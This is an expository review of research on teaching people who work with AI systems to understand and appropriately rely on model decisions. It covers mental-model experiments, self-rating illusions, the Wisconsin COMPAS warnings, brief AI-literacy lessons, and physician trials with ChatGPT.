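# Teaching People Who Work with AI Systems to Understand How a Model Reaches Its Decisions

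## What it means to understand a model's decision, and how it is measured

Many people now use the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in their work. A bank employee might read a recommendation to refuse a loan, or a doctor might read a suggested diagnosis. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from past examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. The resulting rule, called a model, turns an input (the facts of a case) into an output (a score, a label or a text). Large models contain billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers and explain in plain words why a case came out as it did. Employers and regulators nevertheless increasingly expect the people who act on the output to understand it. Some researchers have tried to teach these people, while others have tried to redesign the systems so that people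 need less teaching.

People who work with AI systems have different jobs. Operators, such as call screeners who check a risk score before each decision, use a system all day. Physicians and judges take advice from a system but remain responsible for the outcome. A manager who approves the purchase of a system may never use it, but must judge whether it suits the work. Most of these people are non-specialists, meaning they have no training in machine learning. A cardiologist without that training is a non-specialist, even if she knows far more about hearts than the engineers who built her diagnostic tool.

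Long experience with a machine does not close this gap by itself. In *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, Kieras (1985) asked students and experienced electronics workers, many of them former military technicians, to describe pieces of equipment aloud. Even the experts talked mostly about how to operate a device and seldom about how it worked inside. The face-to-face setting probably explains part of this, because students he later asked directly about the inside of everyday devices said more, though their accounts of complex devices such as television sets were still sketchy.

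### Four things a course might teach

"Understanding AI" can refer to at least four kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the rest. For example, a loan officer might use a system that recommends approving or refusing applications. She might learn how AI works in general, for instance that such systems pick up patterns from old records and can repeat the faults in those records. She might learn which facts about an applicant this particular system uses and how much each counts. She might learn where it fails, perhaps with self-employed applicants whose income varies from month to month. Or she might learn why it recommended refusing a particular applicant.

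AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems in general are, what they can do and how they fail, though European Union law defines the term in its own way. Onboarding is a lesson on one particular system before a person starts to work with it. Decision understanding is narrower and more demanding than AI literacy. It means knowing how a particular system gets from its input to its output well enough to predict what it will do and where it will fail. Whatever the loan officer learns, she will have some picture in her head of how the system works, which psychologists call a mental model and which can be wrong.

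It is not obvious that any of this helps, since most people can use a telephone without knowing how the exchange works. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested this with a small control panel that had a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned the same ten procedures, two for a working device and eight for malfunctions. Half of them learned by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a short text, which presented the panel as the weapons control of the starship in *Star Trek* and traced the flow of power from the ship's supply through a booster into two storage units and on to the weapon. They had to answer every question in a quiz on this material before going on.

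The people who knew the mechanism then learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, against 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the last of them a week later, they responded correctly 80% of the time, against 67%. Kieras and Bovair had also built needless steps into some procedures. After a week, the people who knew the mechanism skipped those steps on 48% of the occasions when they could, against 16% for the rote group. However, the lesson on the mechanism took 19 minutes on average and saved less than 13 minutes of training. The people who took it also more often concluded, wrongly, that the device could not work and gave up without pressing the firing button.

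A second experiment suggests where the benefit came from. Ten people had to find the procedures on their own while thinking aloud. Those who had studied the mechanism found a first working procedure in an average of 7.4 actions, where the minimum was seven. Four of the five who had not studied it took an average of 26 actions to find a procedure that needs five. In the first round of malfunctions, the averages were 9.2 actions for those who had studied the mechanism and 23.1 for those who had not. The difference disappeared with practice, so the knowledge mattered most when the situation was new. All five people without it said at some point that the device seemed unreliable, and three suspected the experimenter of tricking them.

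The lesson in these experiments combined a story, some principles, an account of what each part did, and the connections between controls and parts. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them. People with no lesson tried 24.3 actions on average before they reached the right result. People who had studied the story and the (fictional) physics of the weapon, and had passed a test on it, tried 17.7. People who had learned which control governed which path of the power tried 6.3, with or without the story and the account of the parts. Only knowing the connections had a statistically significant effect. The two groups without that knowledge had just five members each, so the experiment cannot rule out that general principles help a little, though they plainly helped much less than the connections did.

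Kieras and Bovair concluded that relevance matters more than depth. Even quite superficial knowledge of a mechanism is useful if a person can infer from it what to do. For AI, this favours teaching how a particular system calculates, or where it fails, over teaching how neural networks learn. The analogy is limited because the panel had only a handful of parts, followed fixed rules and showed much of its internal state in its lights. Its users also knew they had succeeded when a light flashed, whereas a loan officer may not find out for years whether a model's advice was good.

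### What there is to show

Systems differ greatly in how easily a teacher can diagram the way they reach a decision. Some are simple formulas that add a fixed number of points for each of a few facts, so a clerk can redo the sum with a pencil. Such a system is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its whole calculation.

Most modern models are far too complex for that, so developers often add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate method. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, that give each fact in a case a score for or against the output, usually drawn as a row of bars. A loan officer might see a long bar for missed payments and a short one for income. The bars summarise the model's calculation for one case but don't show the calculation itself.

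Many language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, produce step-by-step reasoning text before the answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like a person's working. Researchers can check by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. When the model is a formula, faithfulness is rarely in doubt, since the explanation and the calculation are the same thing. Post-hoc explanations and reasoning text could always be unfaithful, which limits what teaching can achieve. Kieras and Bovair warned that people who learn a mechanism incorrectly may do no better than people who never learned it, and possibly worse. A student who learns an unfaithful explanation well has still learned the mechanism incorrectly, because the explanation itself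 was wrong.

### Asking people whether they understand

The easiest way to judge a lesson is to ask learners to rate their own understanding. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 why this is risky. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, work. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for four of these. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

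The ratings fell. People had thought they understood the mechanisms better than their explanations showed, an error Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not explain the illusion. Other researchers have since found the illusion in both experts and novices.

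One likely source of the illusion is that people may hear a question about how something works as a question about how to use it, and answer that easier question, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a loudspeaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a doctor who can open a diagnostic tool, enter the data and read the score can easily feel that she understands the tool. Tools that answer questions on demand could strengthen the illusion, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people count what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system as their own knowledge.

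Self-ratings remain an imperfect measure of understanding even when people explain the mechanism before rating themselves. In three preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Trying to explain something seems to lower ratings at least partly by lowering people's opinion of their knowledge in general, as well as by exposing a particular gap. A course with hard exercises could therefore end in lower self-ratings than an easy-to-follow lecture that taught less.

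### Asking people to predict

Forward simulation measures understanding without relying on self-report. A person predicts the model's output for each of several new inputs, and the score is the share of predictions that match. A matching prediction counts as correct even when the model is mistaken. Someone who predicts that the bank's system will wrongly refuse a self-employed applicant has therefore passed the test, and also knows enough to overrule the refusal.

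A good prediction score does not show how a person reached their answers. Rawshan and colleagues listened to 20 undergraduates think aloud as they predicted, among other things, how a model would grade wines from five attributes. Many tried to recall an earlier wine with similar values. When the screen showed bars for and against each grade, all of them ended up adding up the bars, which gives a fair guess at the output without understanding why an attribute counts. When the bars showed only how much each attribute mattered, some students learned patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's actual values, a flawed strategy because an attribute's weight depends on its value. Prediction with the explanation hidden is therefore the stricter test of what a person has learned from a lesson.

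### Counting what people do with advice

Employers want this understanding to lead to better decisions, so researchers also record whether people accept or reject the system's advice. Over-reliance is accepting the advice when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong advice accepted. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, measured as the share of right advice rejected. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

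Neither share is enough alone, as an invented example illustrates. A system is right in 80 of 100 cases. A woman who uses it either accepts its advice or ignores it and works out the case herself. When she does the latter, she is right half the time. She then takes a lesson on the system's weaknesses.

| Invented example, 100 cases | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
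| Right advice rejected, of 80 | 8 (10%) | 24 (30%) |
| Correct decisions from accepted advice | 72 | 56 |
| Correct decisions from her own work | 8 of 16 | 18 of 36 |
| All correct decisions | 80 | 74 |

Her results got worse after the lesson, even though her over-reliance fell by a third. She now rejects four more wrong answers, which gains her two correct decisions on average, but she also rejects sixteen more right answers, which loses her eight. Reporting only the fall in over-reliance would make the lesson look like a success.

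The same sum works for other numbers. Let a be the share of cases in which the system is right, q the share that the person gets right alone, o her over-reliance and u her under-reliance. The accuracy of person and system together is then

a(1 − u) + q[au + (1 − a)(1 − o)].

When a is 0.8 and q is 0.5, over-reliance has to fall by more than four percentage points for every point that under-reliance rises for the lesson to improve accuracy. The required fall is larger when the system is more accurate or the person alone is less accurate. In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one, the same pattern of acceptance would take her from 80 correct decisions to 68. If she had instead learned to spot wrong advice without becoming warier of right advice, accepting 8 of the 20 wrong answers and still rejecting only 8 of the 80 right ones, she would have reached 82 in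 the original set-up. Researchers call this complementary team performance, because the result is better than both the system's 80 and the 50 she would get alone. It is uncommon. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) note in *To Err Is AI!* that people with AI assistance often do better than people alone but worse than the system alone.

He and colleagues' own experiment had much the same result as the invented lesson. They asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes with the help of a model that highlighted the words behind its advice. Some participants first practised on eight reviews, in which they corrected the highlights, judged whether the advice was right and got immediate feedback. The advice was wrong in half of these reviews. He and colleagues expected the practice to teach people when to trust the model. Participants relied on it less afterwards, but not more appropriately,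 and the researchers suspect that seeing its weaknesses early led people to underrate it.

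## Written warnings for judges and short lessons for students

A written warning is far easier to provide than the practice session that He and colleagues gave their participants, and a court can order one. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a written warning for a computer-generated risk score that judges see before sentencing.

### The cautions that Wisconsin required

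Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a tool Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for pretrial risk, the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and imposed two consecutive sentences totalling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

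Loomis appealed, partly because he could not challenge the formula without seeing it. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the facts. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could check what went into the calculation, but neither he nor the judge could check how COMPAS used that information. The two sides also disagreed about how the tool used gender. Loomis said it treated gender as a cause of crime, while the State said it only compared each offender with others of the same gender.

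The Supreme Court allowed judges to go on considering the score, within limits. A score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits in writing and add five cautions:

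- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs the facts and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
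- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These cautions are relevant, but a judge can't tell from them how to use the risk scores in front of her. She learns that the scores may overrate minority offenders, but not by how much or in which cases. In its reasoning, the court gave a more useful example, taken from Wisconsin's Department of Corrections. An offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision before will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge could look for that pattern in a particular file, but the court did not include it in the required cautions.

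Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem" in the case. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. They had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief, though Abrahamson thought the court "needed all the help it could get." She also cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If the study is right, a court could replace the secret formula with a simple one instead of warning judges about it.

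Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it. Outsiders can't easily tell which a judge has done. Loomis's judge later said he would have given the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly on that basis. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court was right to worry about the scores but wrong to expect human oversight to solve the problem. According to the paper, appealing to judges' discretion eased the court's concerns without reducing the harm.

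### Testing the warning

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested whether people use a score differently after reading such a warning. They asked 878 lay Americans with jury experience to make bail decisions in past cases. The researchers used fifty cases and knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

The Wisconsin warnings changed how likely participants thought a defendant was to reoffend and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend. Someone who surveyed only their opinions might have concluded that the warnings worked.

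Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective by rewriting them in plain language and telling participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. They also dropped the step in which participants first decided without seeing the prediction, and in another version they included more cases of violent crime. None of these changes affected the results. Feedback on past decisions, with a reward for correct ones, had a small effect that was only weakly significant. When the researchers combined this feedback with strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less often, but they followed it less when it was closer to the truth.

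The participants were not judges, and bail is a different decision from a sentence. A judge has legal training, must explain her reasons and knows that a higher court may review them, so she may read a warning more carefully than a paid volunteer does. But she would face the same difficulty, because the five cautions don't help her tell a good score from a bad one.

### A four-minute lesson on ChatGPT

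A lesson can go further than a warning by explaining why a system makes mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried this with final-year students at Estonian high schools. They invited 72 schools, ten of which took part, and randomly assigned the students to two groups. The taught group read a text explaining that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next piece of text. The lesson also covered ChatGPT's risks and limitations, with screenshots of false answers, and gave tips on using it wisely. The control group read only the opening part, a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. On average, the taught group spent 4.3 minutes reading and the control group 0.9.

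The students then worked through eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used in October 2024, when the experiment took place. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For these, Puppart and Aru chose answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a critical reader should find. Students decided whether to use each answer, and if they declined, they picked their own from a list that left out ChatGPT's suggestion.

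| | Taught group (19 students) | Control group (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |
| Average time for the first decision | 1.56 minutes | 1.64 minutes |
| Feels better informed about how ChatGPT works (1 to 4) | 3.37 | 2.77 |
| Feels better informed about using it wisely (1 to 4) | 3.42 | 2.77 |
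| Feels better informed about its limitations (1 to 4) | 2.95 | 2.77 |

The difference in under-reliance was statistically significant (chance alone would seldom produce one so large), but the difference in over-reliance was not. Students who had the lesson felt significantly better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which they most needed to know about for the puzzles.

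The lesson doesn't seem to have made students check the answers more thoroughly, since they took no longer to decide. Across both groups, students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, and the same was true of the right answers. Taking longer was therefore linked to more scepticism in general rather than better judgement about which answers to trust.

Scepticism also did little to help the students. In total, they rejected 69 wrong answers but then found the right one only 22 times. A student who rejected a right answer could not then solve the puzzle, because that answer was no longer on the list. The lesson probably lowered the taught students' scores. If both groups were equally good at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, the taught students got about 3.2 of the eight puzzles right and the control students about 3.8.

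With only 36 students, the experiment cannot settle whether the lesson reduced over-reliance. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval (a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the lesson may have cut over-reliance nearly in half or made it worse. Researchers would need about 250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its data justify. For under-reliance, the interval runs from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 33, so the lesson probably made it worse, by an amount anywhere from trivial to severe.

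Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. This is understandable, since those students had hardly taken the lesson, but it removed the hastiest readers from the taught group while similar students may have stayed in the control group. The exclusion could make the lesson look better or worse than it was, depending on how the excluded students would have handled the puzzles.

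### Short texts that did help

Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. Puppart and Aru report that Chiang and Yin showed in 2021 that a short text could significantly reduce over-reliance by warning people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text on AI literacy. Their text took about as long to read as the Estonian one, so reading time does not explain the different outcomes. Puppart and Aru note that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a well-known chatbot. Morrill and Noetel also worked with university students, who may be better at checking an answer than high school students.

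Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested something even shorter, a disclaimer next to a language model's answer that encouraged people to verify it. They asked 400 participants to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs, one with 403 chickpeas and one with 856 jellybeans. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus, so participants had a reason to use good advice and ignore bad advice.

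One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with the disclaimer. A third saw it with highlights on the words the model was least certain about. The fourth saw it without the final answer, so they had to work out what the advice implied.

The interventions reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on advice in general, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Leaving out the answer made people better at trusting themselves when they should, but they took much longer. The highlights had the least effect. Puppart and Aru cite the experiment as evidence that disclaimers reduce both kinds of error, which is more favourable than Bo and colleagues' own conclusion.

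The difference between the logic questions and the jars may come from whether people can check the answer. Someone who doubts an answer to a logic question can reread the passage and look for the flaw, but a reminder to verify an estimate of 900 jellybeans is of little use when all a person can do is look at the jar again. However, Bo and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation, and two questions of each type are too few to establish it.

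### People who already know about AI

Other studies compare people who already differ in how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), whose work Puppart and Aru also summarise, found that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to be less prone to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians how familiar they were with machine learning. Those who answered "not at all familiar" were seven times more likely than those who answered "extremely familiar" to choose the treatment an AI system recommended.

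These comparisons are correlational, because the researchers did not decide who would know about AI. People who know a lot about AI may also have more education, more experience with computers or more confidence in their own judgement, and any of these could change how they treat advice. Teaching someone the same facts might therefore not give them the same habits. The result for clinicians is also limited, because following recommendations more often is over-reliance only when the recommendations are wrong.

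Even if the correlation reflects an effect of knowledge, we can infer little from it about short lessons. An "extremely familiar" clinician has probably learned about machine learning over months or years. She is more like someone who has finished a long course, such as the twenty-hour course a group of physicians in Pakistan took, than a student who has read a text for four minutes.

### Learning by playing the model

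*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, replaced reading with role-play. Participants acted as a language model and went through three stages of its training. They first guessed the next word of a text, then answered questions by imitating example answers, and finally chose between two acceptable responses to earn a reward. A score on the screen rose or fell with each choice, and a chatbot tutor answered their questions. A control group watched an eleven-minute video on the history of AI.

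The 274 participants, all US adults, then talked to an AI agent that tried to influence them. Depending on the group, the agent asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried by any means to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels and promoted some as "Featured". The role-players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who had watched the video. The effect was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 1% to 66% lower odds. This figure is an average over the three situations, so it does not show how well the lesson works in each.

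The outcome here is persuasion. Unlike advice, a request for a charitable donation has no correct answer, so someone who declines has not necessarily made a better decision. Among those who paid, role-players gave more to the charity than the control group, an average of $71.81 against $62.54, and less to the agent without a cause, $43.18 against $60.82. They may have learned to distinguish good requests from bad ones, but comparing only those who paid provides weak evidence, because the lesson may have changed who paid.

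Fan and colleagues also report higher AI literacy among the role-players, but participants rated their own literacy. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust is unlikely to explain the difference in persuasion. More plausibly, the lesson worked because it dealt with persuasion directly. Participants saw manipulative messages, produced persuasive messages about losing weight, and were shown how models use emotional appeals and personal details. The researchers then tested them with an agent that personalised its messages to them, so they had already practised what was being tested.

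### Naming a failure or urging caution

General caution can lead to fewer correct decisions. The woman in the earlier invented example accepted 84 of 100 answers before her lesson, and 72 of those were right. When she decided on her own, she was right half the time. Suppose a warning that "AI can make mistakes" leads her to reject one in six of the answers she would have accepted, without any idea which ones are wrong. She then rejects 14 more answers, of which 12 were right on average, and gets seven of those cases right herself. Her total falls from 80 correct decisions to 75.

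More generally, let p be the share of the advice she accepts that is right, and q the share of cases she gets right alone. If she rejects n more answers at random from those she would have accepted, the expected change in correct decisions is

n(q − p).

A general warning to be cautious helps a loan officer only if she is more accurate alone than the advice she has been accepting. A warning about a specific failure can help even if she isn't, because it changes which answers she rejects. Suppose the bank's system is right about only 30% of self-employed applicants and she is right half the time. She will make fewer mistakes if she relies on her own judgment for those applicants, even though she would make more if she did so for everyone else.

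More caution would have made the Estonian control students less accurate. Of the ChatGPT answers they accepted, 59% were right, even though half of all the answers were wrong. When students in either group rejected a wrong answer, they solved the puzzle only 32% of the time. The taught group had read about ChatGPT's limitations, but this apparently did not help them see which of these eight answers to distrust.

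Chiang and Yin's text, which named a condition under which the system gets worse, also fits the idea that specific warnings work better. Puppart and Aru's summary of the result covers only over-reliance, so it does not show whether people also began to reject good advice. In the bail experiment, participants learned general facts about COMPAS and made the same decisions as before.

Two results fit this pattern less well. Morrill and Noetel's text was about AI literacy in general, yet it reduced both kinds of error. The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment named no failure but still helped on the logic questions. Perhaps a general reminder works when it prompts people to check something they can check. The Estonian students could in principle have checked the puzzles too, but their results suggest that many lacked the skill or patience. People deciding on bail could not check a prediction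 about the next two years.

None of these experiments gave one group a specific warning and another a general one on the same task, so the comparison depends on studies that also differ in participants, systems and measures. If the explanation is right, general warnings will do more harm as models improve, because more of the answers that wary people reject will be right.

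## A twenty-hour course for physicians in Pakistan

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run three randomised trials with physicians who had studied AI for hours rather than minutes. The group, led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, tested whether ChatGPT improves physicians' diagnoses, what happens when its advice is wrong, and whether on-screen signals help physicians notice the errors. Several accounts of the trials also draw conclusions about the training, but these are much harder to justify because every physician in every group had received it.

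### What the physicians had learned

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 20-hour course that taught physicians what large language models can do, how to write prompts (the questions and instructions a user types in) and how to evaluate the output critically. LUMS's account of the first trial adds that they learned to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. The registry listing for the second trial, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, sets a looser formal entry requirement of at least ten hours of structured training on ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice.

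The course mostly teaches AI literacy, with some onboarding to ChatGPT, rather than how the model reaches its decisions. The trials measured how good the physicians' diagnoses were, not whether they could predict ChatGPT's answers.

### Diagnosis with and without ChatGPT

The first trial, later published in *Nature Health*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty physicians entered and 58 finished. The researchers randomly gave some of them GPT-4o in addition to their usual resources. The others could use anything that wasn't a language model, such as the research database PubMed or Google without its AI summaries, according to Veeva's listing *the impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. Everyone had 75 minutes for up to six written cases.

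*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, describes how physicians would be scored on more than their final diagnosis. They had to list three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their top choice and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to marked the answers.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. Part of the gain may reflect fuller answers rather than better judgement, since a chatbot can quickly produce the lists that earned points, but fuller answers are unlikely to explain all of a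 difference this large.

GPT-4o working alone scored even higher, 11.5 points above the physicians who could consult it. Even after a course in prompting and evaluating output, they did not make full use of its help. They outperformed the model in 31% of cases, however. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved "red flags, contextual factors" that the AI seems to have missed. (In medicine, a red flag is a sign that something serious may be wrong.) A lesson on one system's errors could start from that observation.

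### When the advice is wrong

The second trial ran from June to August 2025 and appeared in *NEJM AI*. All 44 physicians could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on the same six cases. Half saw the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Reading the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, the journal group's summary service.

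| | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the harm in the altered cases, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases and all six were about equally hard, this group's reasoning score on the altered cases would be about 62%, some 23 points below the other group's. They would also have put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases. We can't calculate a rate of over-reliance from these figures, since some physicians never opened the advice and others may have made mistakes of their own.

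The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. The 14-point gap between physicians given good advice and those given partly wrong advice combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Physicians with no advice might have scored higher or lower than the misled group. In the first trial, physicians without GPT-4o scored only 42.6%, which is weak evidence that partly wrong advice could be better than none, because different physicians took part and the cases may have differed.

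Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who had not yet started clinical work. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions with reliable AI help, authoritative but flawed AI help, or no help. Comparison with the no-help condition showed that misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. Nobody knows whether the same is true of the physicians in Lahore.

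### No untrained physicians

The researchers randomly assigned access to GPT-4o in the first trial and the quality of its advice in the second, but they did not randomly assign the course in either. The first trial measured how much the model helps trained physicians, and the second measured how much wrong advice worsens their performance. Neither trial shows whether physicians who never took the course would have done better, worse or the same.

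In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) writes of the second trial that the course did not prevent the harm in this group, but that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) likewise says only that the training "did not eliminate" automation bias.

Other accounts make stronger claims. The first trial's abstract concludes that there is a "critical need for AI education", and LUMS calls training in evaluating AI output essential for safe adoption. Both may be right, but the trial can't show it because everyone took the course. The newsletter AI-Rx draws the opposite lesson from the second trial and says "This isn't an education problem." It also attributes the 14-point fall to "AI exposure", even though both groups had ChatGPT.

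*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), an American trial, gave some of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4 but did not test any training. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8. These physicians had far less to gain than those in Lahore because they already scored 74% without the model, and they also used an older model. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the course with the difference between their 2-point gain and the 27.5 points in Lahore. Another group that started low also gained a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for students without it.

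To measure the course's effect, researchers could randomly assign half of the physicians who want it to start now and half to wait, then test everyone after the first half finished and before the second half began. Within each half, some physicians would get no AI advice, some correct advice and some advice with planted errors. If the errors lowered untrained physicians' scores by 21 points and trained physicians' scores by 14, the course would have prevented a third of the harm. If both groups lost 14 points, it would have prevented none. The waiting list matters because physicians who volunteer for a 20-hour course may already be more careful with AI than other physicians.

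Such a trial would have to be much larger than the ones in Lahore. Judging by the confidence interval in the second trial, researchers would need about 240 physicians in the four groups with advice to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 21 and 14 points. They should also report how often physicians reject correct advice, because the short lesson in Estonia probably increased that error and a longer course could do the same.

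No published trial seems to have made this comparison. Sánchez's search, last updated in August 2026 and excluding preprints, found only one randomised trial on whether training protects physicians from wrong advice, the second Lahore trial. Trials that do have an untaught group tested something else. Fan and colleagues compared their role-playing lesson with a video, but measured persuasion. The closest medical example is *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, in which 186 fourth-year medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's standard warning about mistakes. The one-line warning failed, but that is weak evidence about the effect of 20 hours of teaching.

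### Does medical experience protect more?

Knowing more medicine might protect physicians from AI errors, even if a course on AI doesn't reliably do so. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez describes in detail, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

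| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that checked its radiologists only on such cases would have seen hardly any benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic, because the researchers had invented the AI product, its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings.

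Smaller studies suggest the same. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that residents with more advanced radiology training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). That study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

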